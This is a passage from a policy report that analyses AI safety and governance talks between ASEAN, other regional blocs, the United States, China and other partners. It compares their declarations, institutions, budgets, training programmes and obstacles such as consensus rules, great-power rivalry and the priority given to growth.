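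Companies also offer training and policy advice. Google's charitable arm supported AI Class ASEAN, an online course that Malaysia's digital minister and ASEAN's secretary-general helped launch, according to Cilisos' *ASEAN Foundation Launched AI Class ASEAN in Malaysia, Supported by Google.org*. In April 2026 the US-ASEAN Business Council and its Philippine counterpart held a roundtable on private-sector proposals for the Philippines' year as ASEAN chair, and they prepared the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for it. American companies joined the ministers' roundtable in Singapore the next month.

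Companies mostly share what they have decided to publish. The 2026 contributors called for cooperation but exempted "sensitive intellectual property", and they listed secure access for outside testers as still needing research. They also want outside authorities to know when a company is using a powerful model internally before release. None of the companies promised the conference any of this. Teo complained in 2026 that countries were becoming reliant on AI systems they "cannot fully inspect" and had little idea who decides on access.

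A company can therefore help to set the research agenda and gain goodwill without giving outsiders access to its unreleased models. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but without developers, the conference's participants would know less about the systems they were discussing. The organisers could ask for more in return, for instance that each company wanting a place on the steering committee let Singapore's institute test one model before release and publish the results.

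### Do unofficial talks lead to official agreements?

Supporters of unofficial talks say experts work out ideas that governments later adopt. In AI safety, the ASEAN AI Safety Network comes closest to a documented case of this. A research centre, the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, led the feasibility study for the network, according to Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem*.

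In *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*, Yeoh and Tan (2025) argued for regional cooperation on AI risks that cross borders. Jun-E Tan, a researcher at a Malaysian think tank, had spoken at AI Safety Asia's roundtable on Malaysia and Thailand in January 2025. In a 2025 opinion piece, Chua and two co-authors proposed that Malaysia use its year as ASEAN chair to create an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Malaysia's government may already have had this plan, so it is unclear who thought of it first.

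The example was also partly official. The centre that did the study belongs to a state corporation, and Yeoh worked there. It began the study after ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the project, so its experts were working out the details of a government plan. The research brief behind ASEAN's AI roadmap also had official backing, from USAID.

The scientists' red lines have had no such sponsor. Senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about them in Beijing in 2024, according to the organisers, who had reason to describe the meeting favourably. More than two years later, the red lines do not appear in the published summaries of WAICO's founding agreement or in ASEAN's main AI statements with the United States and Japan.

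Scientists who meet officials do not necessarily influence policy. In July 2025 Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton and other AI experts and spoke of steering AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Almost the same words appeared among WAICO's aims a year later, but Chen was very likely repeating an official phrase, and there is no sign that the scientists suggested it. Two days after the meeting, China issued a plan for global AI governance with detailed safety proposals, though its implementation remained unclear, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Officials must have written nearly all of the plan before the scientists finished their statement.

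The 2026 London statement may have had more influence. It dealt with AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological misuse and the need for better testing, and nine governments put all three into the Paris declaration that November. The scientists may have helped persuade them, but governments had also watched AI models break into real companies' systems that summer, which probably persuaded them more than any statement did.

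Governments rarely adopt the boldest papers from unofficial talks, but they are more likely to adopt work that an official body has asked for and knows how to use. Experts who want results from ASEAN would do well to find such a body before they start writing.

Singapore has the best opportunity to do this. Lee Wan Sie of IMDA spoke at an AI Safety Asia roundtable, helped write the 2025 Consensus and sat on the 2026 steering committee. According to Chua and colleagues, Singapore also leads ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance. The group could adapt the conference's ten principles on agents into a voluntary supplement to ASEAN's AI guide for the digital ministers to approve in 2027. Officials from Vietnam, Indonesia and the other members could then rewrite the principles.

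## What the talks have produced beyond declarations

Most of the official talks have done less for safety than even a voluntary supplement on AI agents would. Nearly all the talks have led to a joint text that mentions AI, and several have led to work plans. China has launched AI centres for Southeast Asia, and South Korea has helped ASEAN open a computing facility. But no major power is known to have tested a model for safety with a bloc, and none has accepted a binding duty to a bloc on AI safety.

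### Fifteen sets of talks compared

In the table, "done" means the parties have adopted the text, or the institution or project exists. "Promised" means the parties have announced the item or agreed to it, and "absent" means no example is known. Only items that clearly involve AI count. A work plan counts as done once the parties adopt it, even if nobody has carried it out. Question marks show doubtful cases.

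| Talks | Declaration | Work plan | Institution | Joint technical work | Binding obligation | Who attended | Lead ministry or body | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–ASEAN | Done | Done? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Leaders, ministers, companies | Foreign affairs | Absent |
| China–ASEAN | Done? | Done | Done | Done? | Absent | Leaders, ministers, companies | Industry, planning, internet regulator | Absent |
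| Japan–ASEAN | Done | Done | Promised | Promised? | Absent | Leaders, ministers | Communications | Absent? |
| South Korea–ASEAN | Done | Promised | Done? | Absent | Absent | Leaders, ministers | Foreign affairs | Absent |
| India–ASEAN | Done | Absent | Absent | Promised | Absent | Leaders, ministers | Foreign affairs | Absent |
| EU–ASEAN | Promised | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ministers | Foreign affairs | Absent |
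| China–Africa | Done | Done | Absent | Promised | Absent | Leaders, AU Commission | Foreign affairs | Absent |
| EU–African Union | Done | Promised | Absent | Absent | Absent | Leaders | European Council | Absent |
| China–CELAC | Done? | Done? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Presidents, ministers | Foreign affairs | Absent |
| EU–CELAC | Done | Promised | Promised | Absent | Absent | Leaders, research ministers | Research | Absent |
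| WAICO | Done | Absent | Promised | Absent | Promised? | 38 founding states | China's foreign ministry | Absent |
| ASEAN defence ministers and eight powers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Defence ministers | Defence | Absent |
| REAIM summit, 2026 | Done | Absent | Promised | Absent | Absent | States, companies, experts | Foreign affairs, defence | Done? |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Done | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent? | States, campaigners | Foreign affairs | Absent |
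| Unofficial talks among scientists | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Scientists, officials, companies | None, or Singapore's IMDA | Done |

The American work plan probably covers AI, but it is a doubtful result because its text does not appear to be public. China and ASEAN's declaration is also doubtful because it is unclear whether they adopted the "AI+" initiative. China and ASEAN's joint technical work consists of applied projects such as inspecting power lines in Laos, and it is hard to tell how much of the work the Lao engineers did.

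The institution South Korea has contributed is a high-performance computing facility in Jakarta, probably the one that ASEAN's leaders welcomed in May 2026. The facility is equipment, but it can be counted as an institution because somebody has to run it and decide who may use it. Japan's research network has completed joint projects with Southeast Asian institutions, but none of the projects is known to have tested an AI model for safety. Japan's planned safety benchmarks could eventually cover frontier models.

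China and CELAC adopted a declaration and a plan, but CELAC's members only said they were willing to analyse the plan. WAICO's treaty will bind its members once it enters into force, but none of its known provisions requires anything specific on AI safety. In Geneva, governments have yet to decide whether their rules on autonomous weapons will be binding. The REAIM document names loss of control and superintelligence as risks of military AI but sets up no work on frontier models.

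### Centres and courses outnumber tests

If doubtful cases are counted, thirteen of the fifteen sets of talks have produced a declaration and six have produced a work plan. Two have produced an institution, and one has produced joint technical work, though none of that work is on safety.

China alone has launched three AI centres for Southeast Asia and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries. Only four joint testing exercises are known to have involved people from Southeast Asia, and none came out of talks between a major power and a bloc. They were Singapore's red-teaming exercise in late 2024 and three rounds of testing by the international network of safety institutes.

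The totals reported for centres are weak evidence of results. In Nanning, China had collected more than 450 "AI application scenarios" by late 2025, according to Cory. A scenario is a possible use of AI, such as diagnosing patients or directing traffic, and it counts whether or not anyone builds the system. ASEAN's November 2025 overview of its relations with China lists digital work plans but does not mention AI, although China had launched the application centre two months earlier. The secretariat may not have updated that passage.

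ASEAN's record of its foreign ministers' meetings in July 2026 covers all eleven dialogue partners in the same format, so they can be compared. Twelve of its 272 paragraphs mention AI, in the sessions with eight partners. Some of these paragraphs describe steps already taken. Russia and ASEAN had adopted a digital work plan for 2026 that includes AI. Canada had started regular consultations with ASEAN's digital officials, and the two sides were drafting a plan for 2027. But the ministers mentioned AI safety only in the session with Japan, where they "looked forward" to cooperation on it.

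The ASEAN foreign ministers' sessions with Australia, New Zealand and Britain did not cover AI. This is surprising in Britain's case, because it has one of the world's leading public bodies for testing frontier models. That expertise evidently did not lead the British government to put testing on the agenda, though British specialists may still offer it through other channels, as they have with Singapore.

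In the same record, the ministers "encouraged more ASEAN countries" to join WAICO, a warmer response than they gave China's other AI proposals. This did not oblige any country to join, and at least two of the four ASEAN members known to have signed the agreement had already done so.

### Does it matter which ministry leads?

China's two ministerial roundtables offer the best comparison, since they took place in the same city a year apart. The state planning commission co-hosted the first, which led to a centre for applying AI. The internet regulator had a leading role in the second, where the organisers released an initiative on AI ethics and safety. This fits the idea that regulators bring up safety more often than economic ministries do. But AI had also advanced a lot in that year, and the second meeting still promoted many products.

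Japan offers some further support for the idea that the ministry in charge affects what talks produce. Its communications ministry, which regulates telecommunications as well as promoting them, obtained the most specific promise on testing. In the American case, however, a change of government mattered more than which ministry was in charge, since the State Department led talks on shared principles under Biden and on supply chains and exports under Trump. With only two regulators in the sample, the question remains open.

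It is also hard to show that naming a technical body leads to more specific commitments. Japan's statement names ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance and includes a promise to develop tests with it. The 2024 American statement names the same group but includes no such promise. ASEAN does not yet have its own testing body, so no partner could have paired its institute with one.

The international network of safety institutes brings testing bodies together, and its members have run joint tests. This suggests that such bodies help, but the interest in testing may have come first, since governments that already want to test models are the most likely to set up an institute and join the network.

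### Completion rates close to 100 percent

ASEAN and its partners report good results for their general plans. In July 2026 the foreign ministers of ASEAN and the United States welcomed the "full implementation of all measures" in their 2021–2025 plan, a year ahead of schedule. ASEAN and Canada also reported full implementation of their plan, and the ASEAN-India plan had already reached 100 percent. The *Plan of Action to Implement the ASEAN-China Comprehensive Strategic Partnership (2026-2030)*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the implementation of the previous ASEAN-China plan "successful" but gives no figure in its opening passage.

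Completion rates cannot distinguish good partnerships from poor ones when almost all of them are at or near 100 percent. It is also unclear what the figures count. In July 2024, ASEAN and the United States reported completing 98.37 percent of their plan. Three months later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) claimed only "significant progress in fulfilling" 98.37 percent of the commitments. Neither explained how the figure was calculated. If every measure counted equally, the smallest plan that could give 98.37 percent would have 123 measures, two of them unfinished.

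The United Nations plan with ASEAN had a similarly fast start. At a summit in Phnom Penh in November 2022, less than two years into the five-year plan, Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos Jr. announced that 120 of its 140 "action lines" (86 percent) had been achieved, according to the Philippine News Agency. The announcement credited "the country" with this, but the plan belongs to ASEAN and the UN as a whole, so it is unclear whose work the figure measures.

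These rates are weak evidence about AI in any case, because the American plan and its annex predate the leaders' AI statement of October 2024. No one appears to have published a similar count for the statement's twenty commitments, though it would not be difficult to make one. For each commitment, officials could list the activity, date, cost and participants, and say which commitments had led to nothing.

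Outside researchers already do something like this for larger summits. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects some of the promises from each G20 summit and checks what every member has done about them by the next one. A member gets 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The group has usually found average compliance of around 70 percent, but a score of 0 converts to 50 percent, so a government that only partly keeps each promise still gets 50 percent. An outside score with published evidence is still more useful than a self-assessment, and ASEAN's partnerships do not appear to have a regular one.

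Earlier themed years between ASEAN and China give a rough idea of what to expect from their 2027 year of AI cooperation. They made 2018 their year of innovation and adopted a five-year science and technology plan in December 2021. They made 2020 their year of digital economy cooperation, set up a yearly digital ministers' meeting in 2021 and adopted an action plan in January 2022. If the 2027 year follows a similar timeline, a joint AI plan could come between 2028 and 2030. However, they might have written the earlier plans without a themed year, and an AI plan would not necessarily cover safety.

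### Budgets without a line for AI safety

Published budgets are a better guide to priorities than completion rates, but they are incomplete. China's yearly payments into its cooperation fund with ASEAN came to 70 million US dollars between 2019 and 2025, but ASEAN's overview does not give AI's share. In July 2026 Canada committed 25 million Canadian dollars to technical cooperation under a planned trade agreement. Canada is also funding a responsible AI governance project, for which ASEAN's record gives no amount.

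The American fact sheet has the same gap. It lists 19 million dollars for more than twenty smart-city projects since 2018 and 2 million for minerals. For AI, it mentions help with ASEAN's roadmap and with the digital economy negotiations but gives no sum. Reporting on training results is just as vague. The ASEAN Secretariat says American support on cybersecurity has benefited "dozens of officials", without specifying what they learned or whether they have used it.

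No evaluation of AI training under any of the fifteen sets of talks appears to be public so far, but monitoring may improve. In May 2026 ASEAN's leaders welcomed a stronger system for monitoring and evaluating their economic plans, and Canada now funds a team in Jakarta that monitors projects under its trust fund. That fund pays for the Canadian AI project, so the team could produce one of the first proper evaluations of AI cooperation with ASEAN.

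### Is training officials a safety result?

Much of what partners offer is training, so any judgment of these talks depends partly on whether training counts as a result. There is a good case that it should. Suppose a health ministry in Laos wants to buy a program that reads chest X-rays. An official who has learned to test AI systems can try it on X-rays from local clinics, count the missed cases and refuse to pay until the supplier fixes the problem. The official can also write the contract so that the supplier must report failures. Without such officials, even a strict law does little, because nobody in the ministry can tell whether a supplier is complying.

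Joint testing also requires trained people. The safety institutes' multilingual test needed human reviewers, and a future test in Khmer or Burmese will too. A training course is one way to find them, and it doesn't require a treaty.

However, many of the courses on offer teach people to build or use AI, which may be valuable but does not make it safer. Officials who gain technical skills may leave for better-paid jobs in companies. When a supplier runs the course, officials may learn its products well but learn little about their weaknesses. Even a trained official in Vientiane cannot examine an unreleased American or Chinese model if the developer refuses access.

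On balance, training should count as a safety result once someone uses it to find or prevent a problem. Before that, it is preparation, and probably worthwhile if the course covers testing, incident reporting or procurement. Attendance figures do not show what a course covered or whether anyone has used it.

A better evaluation would give officials a practical test before the course, just after it and a year later. They could look for ten faults that the organisers had planted in a chatbot, such as a wrong medical dose or a leak of personal data, with different faults each time. If more people applied than the course could take, a lottery could decide who went first, and those still waiting would serve as a comparison group.

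The organisers would then need to find out what happened at work after the training. They could count how many former students were still in public service after two years, how many AI systems their ministries had tested before buying, and how often a test had led a ministry to reject or change a system. They would need to interpret reports of AI failures carefully, since a rise after training could mean that officials had become better at noticing problems.

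This would not cost much. The White House put American spending on a leadership academy for nearly 500 young women in Southeast Asia at just over 1.8 million dollars, or roughly 3,700 dollars each. At that rate, a course for 100 officials would cost about 370,000 dollars, plus the cost of the follow-up. Japan could try it first, because its new AI security training for ASEAN is not due to start until June 2027, which leaves the organisers time to write the first test.

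## Why the talks rarely reach agreement on safety

Governments have found it much easier to agree on courses and AI centres than on testing models. Analysts often blame ASEAN's habit of deciding by consensus, the weak bargaining position of countries that do not build advanced AI, or the rivalry between the United States and China. Differing ideas of safety and changes of government may also play a part. Some evidence supports each of these explanations, but none fits every case. Governments' prioritisation of growth and the shortage of public bodies that can test models seem to explain the most. Consensus matters less than it may seem, since ASEAN used the same rule to adopt its voluntary AI guides and to sign a binding digital agreement in November 2026.

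### Consensus and weak institutions

A government that can block a text can also insist on weaker wording. ASEAN's consensus model "has historically constrained its ability to act decisively", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Friends to All* (2025), an analysis of the October 2025 summit. At that summit, according to RANE, an American risk-analysis company, the leaders created no new way to monitor or enforce their plans for Myanmar and made no progress towards a binding code of conduct for the South China Sea. Members could not act together partly because they disagree about how much of a threat China poses.

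ASEAN also has no institution that can overrule a reluctant member. It lacks a parliament with the power to pass laws, as the National Bureau of Asian Research (2025) points out. Hazremi Hamid, the ASEAN secretariat's senior officer for AI governance, says in GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* that the secretariat's main job is to "facilitate consensus among governments". The secretariat tries to reflect the concerns of companies and civil society groups, but not all of their views make it into the result.

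The best evidence against this explanation is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which ASEAN's members began negotiating in September 2023 and signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that its common rules extend to AI. In May 2026 ministers ordered senior officials to resolve every remaining dispute, and they did so within the month. Members that are ready can start a project and let others join later, so the slowest government does not delay the rest.

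DEFA is due to take effect 180 days after signing, which would be in mid-May 2027. Governments first need approval at home, and a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement. It is unclear what will happen if a member misses the date.

The AI provisions are also among the softest in the agreement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* lists them under "Cooperation on Emerging Technologies". Negotiators had largely finished them by October 2025 because they could agree on broad principles without changing national laws. Rules on data flows and digital identity took months longer. Hamid says the provisions bring the seven principles of ASEAN's voluntary AI guide into a binding agreement. But a company could meet a general principle of transparency in many ways, and the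 foundation expects members to rely more on coordination and training than on formal dispute settlement.

DEFA therefore shows that consensus slows binding rules but doesn't always prevent them. Members kept negotiating for almost three years because they expected to gain a lot. In a statement from ASEAN (2026), the chair of its senior economic officials cited studies suggesting that the agreement could double the region's digital economy to 2 trillion US dollars by 2030. That looks optimistic beside a forecast by Google, Temasek and Bain, cited by Cepeda, that the digital economy will exceed 1 trillion by 2035, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. No minister has a comparable figure for AI safety.

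Weak institutions explain the lack of agreement better than the consensus rule does. *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question* (Rafitrandi and Setiawan, 2026) compares ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement with the bloc's work on payments. In 2019 the region's central banks adopted a framework for linking their payment systems, usually two countries at a time. Five countries signed a wider initiative in 2022, and Indonesians can now pay by scanning a code in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The paper concludes that ASEAN's problem is "not an inability to cooperate" but a lack of equally strong institutions in other fields. The central banks had trained staff and legal authority over payments. Most ASEAN members have no public body with the staff or authority to test AI.

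Forums without a consensus rule have not done much better. Governments could endorse the 2026 REAIM text on military AI individually, but most in ASEAN, the African Union and CELAC did not. China signed up WAICO's founders one by one, but no known provision of their treaty requires them to test a model or report an incident. Changing ASEAN's voting rules would probably speed up its work on AI without making safety a higher priority.

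### What developing countries have to trade

In arms control, each side usually gives up something that the other fears. Most members of these blocs neither build nor test frontier models, so they have no dangerous model to restrict and no test results to exchange. An American developer that gave Lao officials access to an unreleased model would take on a security risk and learn little in return. The exception is Singapore, which has a testing institute. Consistent with this explanation, it is the ASEAN member that the American and British institutes have worked with.

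But companies need more than models to build and sell AI. The table lists what Southeast Asia can offer, with figures from Cepeda, RANE, and Rafitrandi and Setiawan.

| Asset | Size or example | Use in recent deals |
|---|---|---|
| Market | A digital economy of about 368 billion US dollars in 2026 | Access for American goods in return for lower tariffs on some Cambodian exports |
| Minerals | A plant in Malaysia that RANE calls the only large rare-earth separation facility outside China's control | Malaysia dropped its rare-earth export quotas and licensing restrictions for the United States |
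| Data centres | About 35.6 billion US dollars of investment by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, approved by Malaysia in 2021–2025 | Jobs and investment |
| Chip packaging | Thailand's semiconductor industry | A framework deal with the United States on cooperation |

Packaging encloses finished chips and connects them to other parts. AI chips need advanced packaging to move data quickly between processor and memory. Most advanced packaging takes place in Taiwan, so Southeast Asian factories give their governments less influence over AI than the region's large share of ordinary packaging might suggest.

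Data centres are more promising. Rafitrandi and Setiawan report that power demand from data centres in ASEAN's six largest economies could rise from 2.6 gigawatts in 2025 to 10.7 gigawatts in 2035. Developers cannot build on that scale without land, electricity and permits. In return for these, a government could ask the operator to report serious AI incidents, or ask a company that runs its models there to share safety test results in local languages.

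If Malaysia made such a demand alone, investors could go elsewhere. Thailand received applications for data centre and cloud projects worth about 24 billion US dollars in 2025, and Vietnam announced a 2.1 billion dollar AI data centre in early 2026. A common ASEAN condition would close off these alternatives, but it would need the support of governments that hope to win the investment their neighbours lose.

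So far, ASEAN members have mostly used their leverage separately, and for trade. Around the October 2025 summit, the United States reached agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia and preliminary ones with Thailand and Vietnam. Malaysia made concessions on minerals and won exemptions from a 19 percent American tariff, but the Malaysian opposition called the deal "an act of surrender". Neither RANE nor the German Marshall Fund mentions AI safety among the terms of the four agreements. The fund argues that members see more short-term benefit in bilateral deals than in bargaining together, and that this weakens ASEAN.

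Southeast Asian governments had something that Washington wanted, and they asked for lower tariffs in return. Their choice is understandable, since a tariff can close a factory within months. African and Latin American governments with large mineral reserves could face a similar choice.

### A contest over suppliers

Export controls are the clearest evidence that rivalry now dominates the talks. The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls soon affected Southeast Asia, because Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia without importing them, and smugglers can send chips on to China. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export or transit of high-performance American AI chips. The American rule issued just before the Manila summit went further by targeting Chinese companies' remote use of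 servers in the region.

According to the German Marshall Fund, Southeast Asian governments promised in several of the October 2025 trade pacts to work with the United States on measures aimed at other countries, such as sanctions, export controls and investment screening. The fund calls these promises unprecedented. An American official meeting a Malaysian minister about AI is therefore likely to consider who is using the chips a more urgent question than how a chatbot behaves in Malay.

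On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls in a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers running a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

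The draft would not affect open models that users have already downloaded, but its effect on Chinese cloud companies is less certain. *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation*, a Xinhua column by Pitlo (2026), reports that Alibaba Cloud opened two data centres in Johor, Malaysia, in June. If the draft becomes law, the company may need permission to install a restricted model there. A Chinese developer might also need permission to send an unreleased model to testers in Singapore. A rule meant to prevent misuse could therefore make joint testing harder, unless China exempts safety tests or lets foreign specialists run them on servers in China.

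Both powers have large commercial interests in the region. Pitlo lists Chinese stakes in some of the region's best-known online businesses, including Alibaba's control of the shopping site Lazada and ByteDance's majority share of Indonesia's Tokopedia. Premier Li urged China and ASEAN to "ward off interference" at the Manila summit, according to Interaksyon's *Chinese premier lauds 'extraordinary' ties with ASEAN ahead of Trump visit* (2026). Leaders of the big ASEAN economies want closer ties with the United States as well, so few would want an AI text that seemed to favor either side.

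### The two powers talk to each other

The United States and China have continued to discuss AI with each other despite their rivalry. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they made no substantial progress on AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump-Xi Summit*. After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. By late October, officials were discussing whether the next meeting could result in AI cooperation, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

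The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Shenzhen results are therefore even less formal than an ASEAN declaration, which has a written text.

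No bloc took part in these talks. Seven ASEAN members belong to the Asia-Pacific forum that brought Trump to Shenzhen, but they were not included in his meeting with Xi. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Indonesia and other countries in the region had already worried after the May summit that Washington and Beijing would settle matters without them. The Council also says the lack of progress on AI left Southeast Asian companies caught between competing American and Chinese platforms and unable to make long-term plans.

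Talks between the United States and China could still benefit countries that aren't part of them. Most frontier models come from these two countries, so a warning sent quickly from one to the other might stop an incident from spreading. A bank in Manila would benefit less if neither government passed the warning on. ASEAN could ask both governments to share any information its members need to protect themselves, which is a much smaller request than a seat at the talks.

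These meetings also give reason to doubt that rivalry between the United States and China is the main explanation. The two countries have discussed incidents and human control with each other, yet their known AI texts with ASEAN contain neither a channel for AI incidents nor a promise of human control. The European Union and India are less central to the rivalry, but they have promised ASEAN less on safety than Japan, an American ally. Rivalry helps explain why the United States and China bring chips, cloud services and models to these meetings, but it cannot explain why other partners also leave out testing.

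### Different meanings of safety, and growth first

Many officials in the region worry about other problems. Analysts interviewed about the risks of DEFA named data protection, cybersecurity, the accountability of online platforms, and the electricity and water that data centres use (China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026)). None of those quoted mentioned loss of control or the misuse of frontier models. Hamid specialises in AI safety as well as governance, but names regulatory fragmentation as the most consequential risk. Companies and even states could exploit whichever member has the weakest rules, and only eight members have data protection laws.

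Fraud also takes up a lot of attention. Malaysia recorded 47,854 online fraud cases in 2025, with losses of about 700 million US dollars, according to Rafitrandi and Setiawan. They also cite a UN estimate that criminals were forcing around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to work in online scam operations. Given the scale of the problem, it is unsurprising that ASEAN and the United States agreed on scams in 2026 before they agreed on testing models.

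ASEAN governments put growth ahead of safety. The bloc's senior economic officials describe its Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) as "a development and integration tool". Singapore has the most experience of testing AI, but Baharudin reports that its major priority for its year as chair is to help more businesses adopt the technology. Hamid wants each member to adapt its rules to its own circumstances, so that the rules do not scare off investment or put the country at a disadvantage. The African governments that ask for access to AI and protection from present harms are making a similar choice.

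Even so, the parties understand the narrow sense of safety and use it elsewhere. The Philippines and Singapore endorsed a military text that lists loss of control as a risk. China's foreign ministry discussed loss of control in the same week as the Nanning roundtable, though press accounts of the roundtable do not mention the subject. The African Union has used the phrase "existential risks". The same government can use "safety" in the narrow sense with arms-control diplomats and in the broad sense with digital ministers. Those ministers have staff and money for training and data but seldom for testing.

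A clearer definition would therefore help only a little. If the next ASEAN statement defined safety in the strict sense, digital ministers would still have few people who could measure it. The preference for growth is a more serious obstacle, but it need not conflict with testing. A Thai bank, for example, has good commercial reasons to check whether a model leaks account details before using it. ASEAN could present the first joint tests as help for such buyers. That might win over economic ministers who would not pay for research on catastrophic risks.

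### When governments change

Officials negotiating with the United States also have to wonder how long its policy will last. Trump revoked the executive order behind the 2024 statement, and a rule on chips lasted even less time. In January 2025 the Biden administration published limits on sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. An ASEAN government that had spent those months designing its own controls to fit the rule would have wasted much of the work.

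This gives partners a reason to avoid long negotiations and choose projects that can finish within one presidential term, such as short courses and business roundtables. A shared testing programme takes longer because specialists have to agree on a method, translate the questions and repeat the tests on new models.

Some American work has survived the change of president. According to Cory, the State Department kept the main partnership programme with ASEAN and grants for the Standards Alliance and the American National Standards Institute to work with other countries on new technologies such as AI. Both programmes are technical and attract little political attention, which may have protected them. For the same reason, a small testing project run by specialists might last longer than a leaders' statement.

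Changes of government do not explain China's case well. Xi has led the country throughout these talks, yet China's AI texts with ASEAN still contain no joint safety tests. ASEAN changes its chair every year, but this did not stop its Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). Indonesia launched the negotiations, Laos and Malaysia continued them, and the Philippines finished them. A change of government can make a weak promise worthless, but it does not explain why governments make weak promises. In 2024 the United States and ASEAN agreed on wording that contained almost no commitments for a later president to cancel.

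### The nuclear-weapon-free zone

Southeast Asian states have tried before to set a binding rule for a dangerous technology and then persuade the countries that have it to agree. Ten states signed the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty in Bangkok on 15 December 1995, and it took effect in March 1997. Fulcrum's *Why China Supports the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* explains that they promised not to develop, acquire or test nuclear weapons or dump radioactive waste in the zone, but kept the right to use nuclear energy peacefully. NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)* reports that eleven states have ratified the treaty.

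ASEAN asked China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to sign the treaty's protocol, which would also commit them not to use nuclear weapons in the zone. The five powers came close to signing in 2012. In 2016 they reaffirmed their readiness to sign "at the soonest possible time", according to the Carnegie Endowment. China said in July 2025 that it was willing to sign first, and Malaysia's foreign minister said that Russia had also agreed to sign and that the United States was reviewing the treaty (The Daily Star's *Nuclear weapon-free zone*). But in September 2026 Wijaya (2026) still described the protocol as deadlocked.

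The nuclear powers object to details of the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone rather than to such zones in principle. Several have signed similar protocols for Latin America and Central Asia, as The Diplomat's *Can the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone Bring China and the US* (2025) notes. The zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which cover busy sea routes, and it is unclear what the treaty would mean for ships carrying nuclear weapons through them. The powers also disagree with ASEAN about how far their promise not to use the weapons should extend.

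Accounts differ on who is to blame. NTI emphasises American and French objections, while ASEAN told the United Nations that the problem was declarations or reservations by Russia, France and the United Kingdom, which would limit what their signatures meant. The two accounts may describe different stages of the dispute. ASEAN has spent three decades negotiating over these exceptions.

An AI treaty could run into a similar problem. Suppose ASEAN required developers to test powerful models before using them in the region, then asked the United States and China to respect the rule. A data centre in Johor might train a model for a Californian or Chinese company that never offered it to anyone in Malaysia. The two powers would want to know whether the rule covered that model, just as they want to know whether the nuclear treaty covers a passing submarine. ASEAN would be wise to settle such questions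 before asking anyone to sign.

An AI treaty would require its members to give up more than ASEAN's ban on nuclear weapons did, and compliance would be harder to check. ASEAN's members gave up weapons that none of them had, whereas they all want more AI. Inspectors can track nuclear material and visit reactors, but a thief can copy a model onto a few storage drives.

ASEAN has more leverage over AI than over American or Chinese submarines, because its members can regulate companies that build data centres or sell models on their territory. Vietnam's AI law already applies to foreign companies active there. A regional rule could therefore have some effect even if neither the United States nor China signed it. It still could not force developers to show anyone the unreleased models they keep in their home countries.

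The nuclear treaty has also been useful without the protocol, because it binds neighbours who might otherwise suspect one another. An AI treaty between ASEAN's members could do something similar if it required each to warn the others about serious incidents. The nuclear powers show little sign of becoming more flexible soon. The 2026 review conference of the global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to RSIS's *The 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*.

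### Proposals for reform

Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) proposes a binding AI law for all of ASEAN. It argues that the law would reduce risks that cross borders and show that ASEAN can pursue its interests through legal duties. It suggests using Singapore as a practical model and learning from the European Union's AI Act. Singapore is an odd model for a binding law, since its own AI frameworks are voluntary. Another problem is that every member would have to pass and enforce the rules itself. If Vietnam enforced a strict law and Cambodia could not, companies would have a reason to move risky work to Cambodia, which is the outcome Hamid fears.

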